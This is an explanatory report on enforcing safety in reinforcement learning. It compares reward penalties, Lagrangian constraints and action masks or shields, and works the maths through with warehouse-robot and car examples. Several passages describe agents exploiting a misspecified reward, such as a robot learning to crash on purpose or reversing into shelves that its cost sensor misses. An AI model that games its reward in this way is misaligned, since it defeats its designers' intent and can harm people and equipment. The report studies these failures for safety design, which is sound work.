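# Reward penalties and action masking as ways to enforce safety in reinforcement learning

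## Penalties, blocked actions and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change, and a scoring rule written by the designers returns a number, the reward. Over many attempts, the agent learns to favour actions that lead to more reward. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, power grids and driving. Trial and error is risky outside games because some errors break equipment or injure people.

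Designers mostly enforce safety in one of two ways. They can lower the reward whenever the agent does harm (a reward penalty), which discourages harmful actions but leaves them possible. Or they can remove harmful actions from the set the agent may choose from (an action mask). A mask rules those actions out, provided someone can work out beforehand which actions are harmful in each situation, which is often the difficult part for real machines.

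### How an agent learns

A robot carries parcels across a warehouse floor marked out in square cells, with an open stairwell in the middle. The *state* is everything the robot's next decision may depend on, including its cell, its load and the positions of other robots. Its *actions* are moving forward, moving left and waiting. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. When the robot faces the stairwell, an untrained policy might give 0.5 to moving forward, 0.3 to moving left and 0.2 to waiting.

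Suppose the robot earns a reward of 10 on delivering a parcel and nothing otherwise. What it learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards in a run, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the fourth step is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, and a delivery on the sixth step is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.90. If the four-step route runs along the edge of the stairwell and the six-step route keeps clear of it, the route along the edge has the higher return when falls are left out of the calculation.

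*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods with strict guarantees, describes the problem in its standard form, as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

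A Q-learning method estimates Q(s, a), the return expected from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step, it moves that estimate a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the new state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy itself, usually the weights of a neural network. After a batch of runs, it raises the probability of actions that led to more return than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Both kinds of method learn from what the agent has tried, so a penalty for falling down the stairwell has no effect until the robot has fallen, there or somewhere similar.

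### Where each method acts

With a reward penalty, a robot that drives forward and falls receives a reward of, say, −50 instead of 0. Because the penalty comes after the action, it has no effect on the probability of that choice. It changes later choices only as far as the learning algorithm has updated the policy in response.

A mask acts before the choice. It rests on what Krasowski and colleagues call a safety function, φ(s, a), which equals 1 if someone has verified action a as safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The mask sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and scales up the others so that they again add to one:

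masked π(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / (sum of π over all verified actions in s)

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a component called a shield, which at every step removes the available actions that would violate a formal safety specification. The agent then picks one of the remaining actions, and the environment executes it.

Two other methods let the agent choose freely and then alter the choice before execution. Action replacement exchanges an unsafe action for a safe one, either drawn at random from the verified actions or supplied by a failsafe controller that, for instance, always brakes. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the failsafe controller is the only workable option when there is no time to compute the whole set of safe actions. For the robot facing the stairwell, with only forward unsafe, the arithmetic comes out like this:

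| Method | Forward | Left | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, or with a penalty not yet learned | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Action mask | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Replacement by waiting | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Action projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. It suits quantities such as speed. If the policy outputs 1.2 metres per second and the highest speed verified as safe is 0.8, the robot drives at 0.8. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and "forward", "left" and "wait" have no natural one. It also skews exploration because it moves every unsafe action to the boundary of the safe set, so the agent tries boundary actions far more often than the ones inside.

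The term "shield" is used loosely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to any module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions at run time, whether by masking discrete actions or projecting continuous ones. Control engineers use the term "safety filter" for a component that passes safe commands through and modifies unsafe ones. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) stress that shielding differs from overriding because their shield leaves the agent free to take any action that is safe enough. From here on, "shield" means a component, usually computed from a model and a formal specification, that allows only actions after which safety can still be maintained.

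If a controller changes an action after the robot has chosen it, the learning algorithm must record either the proposed action or the one carried out. A discrete mask avoids this problem by removing unsafe actions before the choice. Suppose the robot proposes "forward" and the controller makes it wait. If the algorithm records "forward", it credits that action with the consequences of waiting. If it records "wait", the credit is right, but the action did not come from the robot's own policy, which Q-learning tolerates and policy-gradient methods generally do not. Another option, which Krasowski and colleagues call an adaption penalty, is to record the proposed action and reduce the reward because the safety check intervened. Many designs use both penalties and blocking.

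### Three demands under one word

"Safe" can mean that violations are few on average, that they have a small stated probability, or that none ever happens. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank these as levels of safety and write each as a formula. Let c be zero or less when the robot respects a constraint and positive when it breaks one.

The weakest level only encourages compliance. A reward penalty does this, and so does a limit on the expected total cost of a run:

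E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c₍N−1₎] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over many runs, N for the number of steps and d for the budget. (In this formula c is usually a cost that is never negative, such as 1 for each collision.) A problem that asks for the greatest return under such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. With d = 0.1, a robot complies if it has one collision in every ten runs. It also complies if it has ten collisions in one run out of a hundred and none in the other ninety-nine, because the average is the same. Krasowski and colleagues class both penalties and expected-cost limits as soft constraints, and note that the agent can still explore every action and state, the dangerous ones included.

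The middle level is probabilistic and requires c ≤ 0 to hold with probability at least p at each step. Risk accumulates over steps, so a robot that satisfies its constraint with probability 0.999 at each step, independently, gets through a thousand steps without a violation only about 37% of the time. Könighofer and colleagues instead use the probability of breaking the specification within the next k steps. They warn that if k is too short, an agent may still reach a situation where every action is dangerous.

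The strongest level, a hard constraint, requires c ≤ 0 at every step of every run. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that a system can satisfy all its constraints now and already be unable to satisfy them later. For example, a robot moving at 2 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so if a wall is 1.5 metres away, the robot will hit it. A safety function has to predict far enough ahead to rule out such states. It also has to use a model that covers everything the real machine and its surroundings may do, so the guarantee holds only if the model is right. Krasowski and colleagues add that designers often weaken the specification by leaving out collisions that other parties make unavoidable.

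How strict a safety requirement should be depends on how much damage a violation would do. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts a mobile robot that is allowed a limited number of crashes per run with one that must never hit a pedestrian. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints only where a single violation would be catastrophic, because they require accurate models and make behaviour overly cautious. The paper describes soft constraints as adequate in simulation, for preferences, and for violations the system can recover from. The review recommends combining a hard filter on executed actions with soft reward shaping during training.

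Some benchmarks call a constraint hard even though they don't block the actions that break it. In *HASARD*, a set of tasks built on the video game Doom, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) call a constraint hard when breaking it ends the episode or wipes out the agent's progress. In one task, the agent can step on lava, but doing so takes all its remaining health. In another, the agent must climb down into a cave without a damaging fall. Two of the three algorithms they tested kept leaping in and ending the episode, and one of those two already counted costs as negative rewards. Ending the episode works like a penalty because the agent loses whatever it would have earned afterwards, so it is a soft constraint by the definitions used here. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) also ends the episode when the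 aircraft breaks a hard constraint, but it separately computes a set of admissible actions and blocks the rest.

### During training and after it

A policy that is safe once trained may have caused a lot of damage during training. Soft-constraint methods are typically least safe early on, before the agent has encountered the penalties. This matters little in a simulator, but on a physical robot it can wreck hardware, so Brunke and colleagues call for safety during learning as well as in the finished policy.

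Masking has the reverse weakness. A mask that is present from the first step protects the robot throughout training, but the robot never experiences the stairwell, and nothing in its rewards marks the stairwell as bad. If the mask is removed after training, driving forward may look as good to the robot as any other action. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a deep Q-learning agent (one whose Q-values come from a neural network) in a two-player version of the game Snake. Agents performed better during learning with a shield, but in most of the experiments their final policies were less safe than those of agents trained without one. Adding negative rewards for the blocked actions did not fix this. This is one game, but the mechanism is general enough that researchers reporting results for a masked agent should state whether the mask was still on when they measured safety.

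### Invalid actions and unsafe actions

An invalid action is one the environment cannot carry out, while an unsafe action can be carried out but causes or may cause harm. The same command can be either, depending on the environment. Driving at a wall is invalid in a grid-world simulation where the robot just stays in its cell and loses a step, but unsafe in a real warehouse, where it can damage the robot or injure someone standing in front of the wall.

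Much of the evidence for masking concerns invalid actions. Krasowski and colleagues base the masking formula given above on work by Huang and Ontañón on invalid actions in a game. A mask against invalid actions comes directly from the rules, so it is exact, takes little compute and rarely removes anything the agent could have used. The agent learns faster because it stops wasting steps. A mask against unsafe actions depends on a prediction of what will happen next. If the prediction overestimates the danger, the mask removes good actions, perhaps including the best one. If it underestimates the danger, the mask allows harmful actions. A demonstration that masking speeds up learning in a strategy game therefore provides almost no evidence about whether it will keep a robot out of the stairwell.

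### Two meanings of deadlock

Shielding papers and multi-robot papers use "deadlock" for different things. In the shielding literature it usually means that the mask blocks every action. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) warns that a shield with a fixed limit on risk "may induce deadlocks", and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) makes the same point about shields with a guaranteed probability of safety. If the limit is a 10% chance of a violation and the only available actions carry risks of 40% and 50%, the shield blocks both. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls the corresponding outcome a "shield failure". This report uses *dead end* for a state in which no safe action is left.

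Designers can handle a state with no safe action in several ways, most of which involve a compromise. The shield in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) hands control to a default policy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) falls back on the safest available action and any others within a small margin of it. Könighofer and colleagues define risk relative to the best action, so at least one action always remains, and they describe the result as free of deadlock. In the example above, that remaining action would still carry a 40% chance of a violation. The hypersonic-flight design instead deletes every state without a safe action and repeats this until no such state is left.

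From here on, *deadlock* means only that each of several robots waits for another to move, so none ever does. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) detects it by symptoms such as neighbouring robots slowing down together without getting closer to their goals, or a robot taking too long to reach its next waypoint. Deadlock can occur even where there are no dead ends. If two parcel robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle, waiting is a safe action for each of them at every step, so a mask against collisions will let them wait indefinitely. If they instead keep backing off and advancing without getting nearer to their goals, the term is *livelock*.

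## Theory: what a reward penalty guarantees

Designers who use a penalty first attach a cost c to harm, for instance 1 for each collision. They then choose a weight λ (the Greek letter lambda) that converts cost into lost reward, so that at each step the agent receives r − λc instead of r. An agent that learns from this altered reward is maximising

J(π) = R(π) − λ · C(π)

where R(π) is the expected total reward under policy π and C(π) is the expected total cost. This is still an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and any standard algorithm can work on it.

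If a policy maximises J, no policy with the same or a lower expected cost earns more reward, because such a policy would have a higher J. Each λ therefore gives the best policy for some limit on expected cost, but the designer finds out the limit only after picking λ. Raising λ never raises the expected cost of the best policy, but that cost may stay the same over a wide range of λ and then drop suddenly.

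### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the parcel robot has three options for each trip. A shortcut through a busy aisle earns 10 on average and ends in a collision with probability 0.02. A careful route earns 8 with a collision probability of 0.001. Standing still earns nothing and never causes a collision. The table gives J for each option at several values of λ.

| λ | Shortcut | Careful route | Standing still | Best option |
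|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 50 | 9 | 7.95 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 200 | 6 | 7.8 | 0 | Careful route |
| 1,000 | −10 | 7 | 0 | Careful route |
| 10,000 | −190 | −2 | 0 | Standing still |

The shortcut earns 2 more than the careful route but causes 0.019 more collisions per trip, so the careful route is better once 0.019λ exceeds 2, or λ exceeds about 105. It is better than standing still as long as 0.001λ is below 8, or λ is below 8,000. The robot therefore takes the shortcut when λ is below about 105 and stays where it is when λ is above 8,000.

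The upper end of that range is about 76 times the lower end, so a rough guess would fall inside it. But both ends depend on collision probabilities that designers rarely know before training. If the careful route had a collision probability of 0.01, the range would shrink to 200–800.

Trying several values of λ takes a lot of computation because an agent that learns from r − λc has to retrain for each one. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) avoids this by learning one Q-function for the reward and another for the constraint, and combining them with weight λ only when the agent acts. In its example, one action has values of 10 for reward and −5 for the constraint, and the other has 9 and −1. The agent takes the first at λ = 0 and the second at λ = 0.5. The method is approximate because the constraint values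 are calculated as if the agent will ignore the constraint after the current step. This overstates future harm and makes the agent somewhat too cautious.

Delaying the collision also changes the range of penalties that work. Suppose the robot collects its reward at once but the collision follows 100 steps later, perhaps because a badly stacked load falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366 of its nominal size when the robot chooses its route. The robot then chooses the careful route only if λ is at least about 288, so a penalty of 200, which was enough without the delay, no longer stops it from taking the shortcut.

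### A limit instead of a weight

Designers often know how much risk they will accept but not how much reward to subtract for a collision. A constrained Markov decision process lets them set the limit d directly and maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d. For the parcel robot, let d be 0.01 expected collisions per trip.

The shortcut exceeds this limit, and the careful route uses only a tenth of it. The best policy mixes the two routes. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p and the careful route otherwise, its expected cost is 0.001 + 0.019p, which reaches the limit of 0.01 at p = 9/19. This policy earns 8.95 per trip on average, compared with 8 for always taking the careful route.

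No fixed λ makes this mixture the only optimal policy. The shortcut scores higher when λ is below 105.26, and the careful route is best when λ is between 105.26 and 8,000. At exactly λ = 105.26 both routes score 7.89, and so does every mixture of them, including taking the shortcut every time. A learning algorithm that maximises the penalised reward therefore need not arrive at the 9-in-19 mixture.

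The standard remedy is to adjust λ during training. In this role λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and the function R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) is the Lagrangian. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d))

Here η is a step size. The penalty grows while the agent exceeds its limit and shrinks while it has room to spare.

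This example uses η = 100, starts at λ = 0, and assumes that each round contains enough trips to measure the cost accurately and that the robot always finds the best policy for the current λ. Each round on the shortcut raises λ by 100 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 1, and each round on the careful route lowers it by 0.9. The robot therefore spends the first 106 rounds on the shortcut, at twice the permitted collision rate. After that, λ stays near 105 and the robot switches back and forth between the routes. Because 9 rises of 1 cancel 10 falls of 0.9, it spends 9 rounds in 19 on the shortcut over the long run. Its average collision rate then approaches the permitted 0.01, although the rate in any single round is either 0.02 or 0.001.

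### What zero duality gap does and does not promise

For every λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the reward achievable within the limit. The lowest such bound is the dual optimum, and the duality gap is the difference between it and the true optimum. For the parcel robot, the bound is 10 − 0.01λ up to λ = 105.26 and 8 + 0.009λ from there to λ = 8,000. Its lowest value, 8.95, equals the reward of the best mixture, so the gap is zero.

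*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds for constrained reinforcement learning in general, if rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with something to spare (Slater's condition). The result is surprising because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems usually have a gap. The proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. Reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and blending the frequencies of any two policies gives the frequencies of another policy. The problem therefore becomes a linear program, which has no gap.

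This means that an algorithm can search for the best λ, which has one number per constraint, instead of searching directly among the policies that respect the limits. The bound is a convex function of λ, so any local minimum the search finds is also the global minimum. This result also means that weights and limits describe the same set of trade-offs between reward and cost.

However, this result concerns the best achievable value, and a designer needs a policy that achieves it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which maximising the weighted reward can fail to produce such a policy. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base, which it can do by choosing at random between its two available moves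 at every step. If the weights on both regions are below 1, the agent maximises its reward by spending half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for at least one region. If the larger weight is above 1, it stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, the optimal multiplier, every policy earns the same reward, so maximising it does not single out the optimal policy.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about safety. In its smallest example, an agent can stay put or take a rewarded action that leads to failure, and the designer tolerates a small discounted risk of failure. The penalised and constrained problems share a solution at only one penalty, and at that penalty always failing scores the same as never failing.

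Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid the problem by training a policy that takes the multiplier λ as an extra input and continuing to update λ while the agent operates. Under Slater's condition, bounded rewards and unbiased cost estimates, they prove that the agent meets every limit in the long-run average with probability one, and that its reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to η. An operator cannot stop the updates at an arbitrary moment and keep the current policy, for the reason the parcel robot example illustrates. In the more common approach, which trains the policy and the multiplier together, the policy also lags behind the multiplier. In the three-place example, the multiplier crossed its switching value at about iteration 382,000, but the policy did not change until about 390,000, so the agent fell further behind its requirement during the delay.

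A guarantee on the long-run average suits a monitoring task but is less suited to preventing collisions, because a run of careful trips lowers λ and the robot then returns to the shortcut.

Neural networks and uncertain models weaken the result further. Paternain and colleagues show that if a parametrised policy can approximate any policy to within an error ε, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). They concede that most networks in use cannot represent every policy, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. In their grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, the gap effectively vanished when the algorithm found the exact best policy for each λ, and it grew as they made the policy's view of the map coarser. With the coarsest view, the agent could not learn a successful policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain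 Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample showing that there can be a gap even with unrestricted policies if the agent must respect its limits under the worst case in a range of possible transition probabilities. That gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Penalties large enough to rule out failure

The case for fixed penalties is stronger when the designer accepts no risk at all. Because no failure is allowed, the best policy need not be a mixture, and a large enough penalty can make every unsafe choice worse than every safe one.

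Massiani and colleagues start from the viability kernel, the set of states from which some course of action avoids failure forever. The robot that is 1.5 metres from a wall and needs 2 metres to stop is already outside it. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that a system outside the kernel always fails within some fixed time. Under these assumptions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy that starts inside the kernel is safe and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does no harm, because an optimal policy that starts inside the kernel never incurs it.

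Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simple formula for how large the penalty must be. In their version, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every later step. Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest rewards per step, and let H be the largest number of steps between becoming unable to avoid failure and failing. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and −C from then on. At worst, a safe action earns r_min for ever. The safe action therefore always has the higher value if

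C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 for H = 10 and about 1.7 for H = 100. Because the agent receives a penalty of C at every later step, these values are equivalent to single penalties of about 11 and 173 at the moment of failure.

Dividing by γ^H makes the required penalty grow exponentially with the delay, the same effect that raised the parcel robot's lower bound to 288. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off. With a discount time-scale of 1 and a shelf that takes 5 units of time to cross, the required penalty under their formula is about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit and about 295 if it lasts 5. They conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, designers should penalise the earlier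 one.

Both results assume deterministic dynamics, where a route either leads to a collision or does not, but much of the danger in a warehouse comes from chance. Both of the parcel robot's routes carry some risk, so only standing still is safe in the theorems' sense. A penalty above 8,000 produces that policy, which is the best one with no risk, but the robot then delivers no parcels. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random disturbances as long as the agent can rule out failure whatever happens. Where it cannot, they expect penalties to harm performance and suggest a limit on risk instead, which brings back the problem of the 9-in-19 mixture.

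The bound on the time to failure is restrictive too. In the smooth models common in control engineering, a pendulum tilted just past the point of recovery can take arbitrarily long to fall, so no single H covers every case. Massiani and colleagues suggest approximating such models with ones in which the bound holds.

### Before the policy is optimal

These theorems compare the true values of actions under optimal behaviour, but a learning agent has only estimates of those values, learned from experience.

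The parcel robot has about a 36% chance of completing its first 50 trips on the shortcut without a collision. Until the first collision, its records show a reward of 10 and no penalty for that route, so it makes no difference whether λ is 200 or 2 million.

Once collisions occur, large penalties make the estimates noisier. At λ = 1,000, well inside the range that favours the careful route, the true value of that route is 7. But about one robot in ten will have had at least one collision in its first 100 careful trips, and with exactly one, its average reward is 8 − 10 = −2, which is worse than standing still. A robot that picks the option with the highest estimate will then stop using the careful route, and only an occasional exploratory trip can correct the mistake. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) similarly remark in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*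 that low collision penalties can lead to reckless movement and high ones can discourage exploration. Massiani and colleagues likewise advise using the smallest penalty that is large enough, although in theory any larger one would also work.

The proof by Massiani and colleagues requires the values of safe states to be independent of the values of doomed ones. A neural network estimates both with the same weights, so a huge penalty just beyond the edge of the stairwell can lower the estimates for the safe cells beside it. Massiani and colleagues call it "an important open question" whether a finite penalty still ensures safety for neural network policies.

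With a model of the environment, an agent needs less experience of violations to learn to avoid them. Thomas and colleagues extend their guarantee to an agent that plans with a learned model, provided the model predicts a set of possible next states that always contains the true one. The agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If some action still scores at least as well as earning r_min forever, the action with the highest score is safe. The theorem does not cover the algorithm they ran, which collects its first data with a random policy and averages over several models instead of taking the worst case, because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. In simulation, the algorithm caused fewer violations than the methods they compared it with.

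### Penalties that miss the harm

So far we have assumed that the cost c measures harm correctly. If it does not, even an optimal policy can be dangerous. Suppose the parcel robot registers collisions only through a sensor on its front bumper. Reversing into a shelf then adds nothing to c, so a policy that maximises J may still do it. Krasowski and colleagues point out that an agent can exploit details that a hand-written reward overlooks, and that people who teach a reward through feedback have difficulty conveying rare or conditional constraints. They add that even with a correct reward, the trained policy may meet situations unlike those in training, or may learn to act safely while ignoring its task.

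Even a penalty that measures harm correctly can fail to prevent it because of the rest of the reward. Designers often subtract a little reward at every step to encourage speed. Suppose a robot's trip takes 40 steps at −1 each and delivery earns 10, for a total of −30 without discounting. If the penalty for a crash is 20 and a crash ends the run, a robot that crashes on its first step scores −21, which is better than delivering, so the robot will learn to crash.

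Massiani and colleagues measured how much such additions raise the required penalty, using a simplified model of a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded only arrival at the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. Adding a reward of 1 for being near the right height, regardless of speed, raised the requirement to 111, because a satellite can collect that reward on its way to a crash. Subtracting reward for high speed and thrust raised it to 136, because some safe states then looked worse than states where failure was unavoidable. Rewards given only in safe states do not raise the required penalty, but placing them requires knowing at least roughly which states are safe.

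Replacing a fixed penalty with a limit does not correct a faulty cost function. If the function counts only front-bumper collisions, a robot that must keep them below 0.01 per trip can still reverse into shelves any number of times.

### Fixed penalties or adaptive constraints

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They write about deep learning in general, but much of their argument also applies to safety in reinforcement learning.

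A fixed penalty weight λ may not lead to the right solution. If the careful route has a collision probability of 0.018, the limit is also 0.018, and the robot must use the same route every day, then the careful route is the best permitted option. But it beats the shortcut only if λ is above 1,000, and it beats standing still only if λ is below 444, so no λ selects it. In the theorem of Paternain and colleagues, random mixtures avoid this problem, but many deep learning problems have no equivalent of mixing. Ramirez and colleagues construct one in which every fixed weight leads to a solution that either breaks the limit or ignores the objective. An adaptive multiplier finds the right solution there, but only with extra damping, because the plain update does not converge.

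Their next argument is that penalty weights are hard to tune. In one example, they needed seven training runs to find a weight that removed about half of a network's connections. In another, they tried 20 values across six orders of magnitude on a classifier that had to meet a target of 70%. None of the values met the target when used as penalty weights, but 15 did when used as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier, with 84% accuracy compared with 74% for the nearest fixed weight. The adaptive runs took about 5% longer. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, so the experiment is evidence that multipliers are easier to tune, but not that penalties must fail.

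Their final argument is about accountability. An inspector can check whether the robot meets a stated limit of 0.01 collisions per trip, and anyone who relaxes that limit has to do so openly. Lowering λ from 200 to 100 would make the parcel robot take the shortcut again, but the change could look like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods from their criticism, because these penalise only the amount by which a solution exceeds its limit. For the parcel robot, such a method maximises R(π) − μ · max(0, C(π) − 0.01), where μ is a fixed weight. Any μ above 105.26 makes the 9-in-19 mixture the only optimum. But this penalty depends on the average collision rate over many trips. No reward for a single trip can reproduce it, because one cannot tell from a single collision whether the average is above 0.01. An ordinary reward penalty applies to every collision, including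 those the limit allows. The criticism therefore applies to most reward penalties, though with less force where the limit is zero and the assumptions of Massiani and colleagues hold.

Defenders can argue that fixed penalties are simple, fit existing training software, and suit harms that are a matter of degree, such as wear on the wheels. Ramirez and colleagues accept this for soft preferences. They also concede that adaptive methods can oscillate or diverge, and that a system that satisfies a constraint in training may violate it on new data, although penalties are no better in that respect.

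Penalties also need no model of the environment, because the agent learns from experience what is dangerous. Krasowski and colleagues call this the main advantage of soft constraints, and they see high potential for such methods where unsafe actions do no major damage. Needing no model is an advantage over masks and shields, but not over adaptive multipliers, which learn from the same experience and need only a measured cost and a limit.

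## Theory: what an action mask guarantees

An action mask requires a model, but its safety guarantee holds from the first step of training, whatever the agent has learned. An untrained policy that picks at random among the allowed actions is as safe as a well-trained one. The proof is short, and most of the work in building a mask is meeting the proof's conditions.

### The safety function and the induction proof

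Call a state safe if it meets the specification at that moment, for instance because the parcel robot is neither in the stairwell nor touching anyone. A *verified state* is a safe state with at least one verified action, meaning one for which the safety function φ(s, a) equals 1. Krasowski and colleagues set it to 1 only if every state s′ that the action can lead to meets two conditions:

- s′ is safe.
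- s′ has at least one verified action of its own.

"Every state" includes unlikely outcomes. The exact set of outcomes is usually too hard to compute, so the function checks a larger set that is certain to contain it. The function can therefore reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

The central proposition is that a system that starts in a verified state and takes only verified actions is in a safe state at every step. The proof is by induction. The starting state is safe and has a verified action. Suppose the system is in a verified state after t steps and takes a verified action. The next state is safe by the first condition and has a verified action by the second, so it is also a verified state. The system is therefore in a verified state, and so a safe one, after any number of steps. If the run has a fixed end, the last state only has to be safe, because no action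 follows it.

Krasowski and colleagues state a weaker version of the proposition, that some sequence of verified actions keeps the system safe. The same induction shows that every sequence of verified actions does. A mask relies on this stronger version because it lets the agent choose among verified actions. The proof does not involve the reward, so a badly designed reward can make a robot useless but cannot make it break the specification.

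### Why checking the next step is not enough

A car is at position 6 with speed 2 and must stay below position 10. At each step it changes its speed by at most 1, then moves forward by its new speed. If it speeds up, it lands at position 9 with speed 3, which is allowed. But its next move will take it to 11, 12 or 13. Position 9 at speed 3 is therefore a dead end, meaning a safe state from which every action breaks the rule.

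A mask that checks only the next position allows the car to speed up, because it leaves out the second condition. To include it, let x be the car's position after a move and v its speed. If the car brakes as hard as it can from then on, its remaining moves have lengths v − 1, v − 2 and so on down to 0, which add up to v(v − 1)/2. It can stop in time exactly when

x + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 9

| Choice at position 6, speed 2 | New speed | New position | Position plus braking distance | Mask |
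|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 3 | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 | Forbids |
| Keep speed | 2 | 8 | 8 + 1 = 9 | Allows |
| Brake | 1 | 7 | 7 + 0 = 7 | Allows |

This mask always allows at least one action, because braking is always safe for a car that meets the condition. A car that brakes from position x and speed v moves to x + v − 1, and its remaining braking distance shrinks to (v − 1)(v − 2)/2. These still add up to x + v(v − 1)/2, so if the car met the condition before braking, it meets it afterwards. The mask also forbids only actions that make a crash unavoidable, because a car that fails the condition crashes even if it brakes at once.

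Looking one move further ahead would have caught this dead end, but not those that faster cars run into. A car that has just arrived at position 4 with speed 4 can brake to 7 and then 9, so it passes a two-move check, but it hits 10 on the third move. Krasowski and colleagues describe two solutions. The check can look ahead until it finds a sequence of actions that ends in a permanently safe state, such as standing still. Alternatively, the designers can compute in advance the whole set of states in which the system is able to remain, called a control invariant set. During operation, the check then only has to confirm that every possible next state is in that set.

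We can find such a set by repeatedly deleting every state from which no action leads to a remaining state. For the car, we start with all combinations of speed and position up to 9. The first pass deletes position 9 at speed 2, because even braking takes the car to 10. The second deletes position 7 at speed 3, because even braking leads to position 9 at speed 2, which has already been deleted. The third deletes position 4 at speed 4 for the same reason. When a pass deletes nothing, every remaining state has an action that leads to another remaining state, as the proof requires.

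### How a mask changes learning

A policy network usually gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, a₀ to a₃, whose logits are all 1, so each has probability 0.25. Masking a₂ means replacing its logit with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000. Its probability then falls to practically zero, and the other three rise to 0.33 each.

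After the agent has taken action j and received return G, a policy-gradient method changes each logit i in proportion to

G · (1 if i = j, otherwise 0, minus the probability of i)

The table gives these changes for a run in which the agent took a₀.

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change after a₀, no mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
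| Probability, a₂ masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Change after a₀, a₂ masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The mask replaces the network's logit for a₂ with a constant, so the gradient with respect to that logit is zero. Experience in this state therefore provides no training signal about a₂, which matters if someone later removes the mask.

The policy gradient theorem, which justifies these updates, still applies when a mask outside the network changes the choice of action. The theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the network's weights. Huang and Ontañón point out that in any given state the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The network and the mask together therefore form a differentiable policy, and the update in the last row is the gradient of that masked policy.

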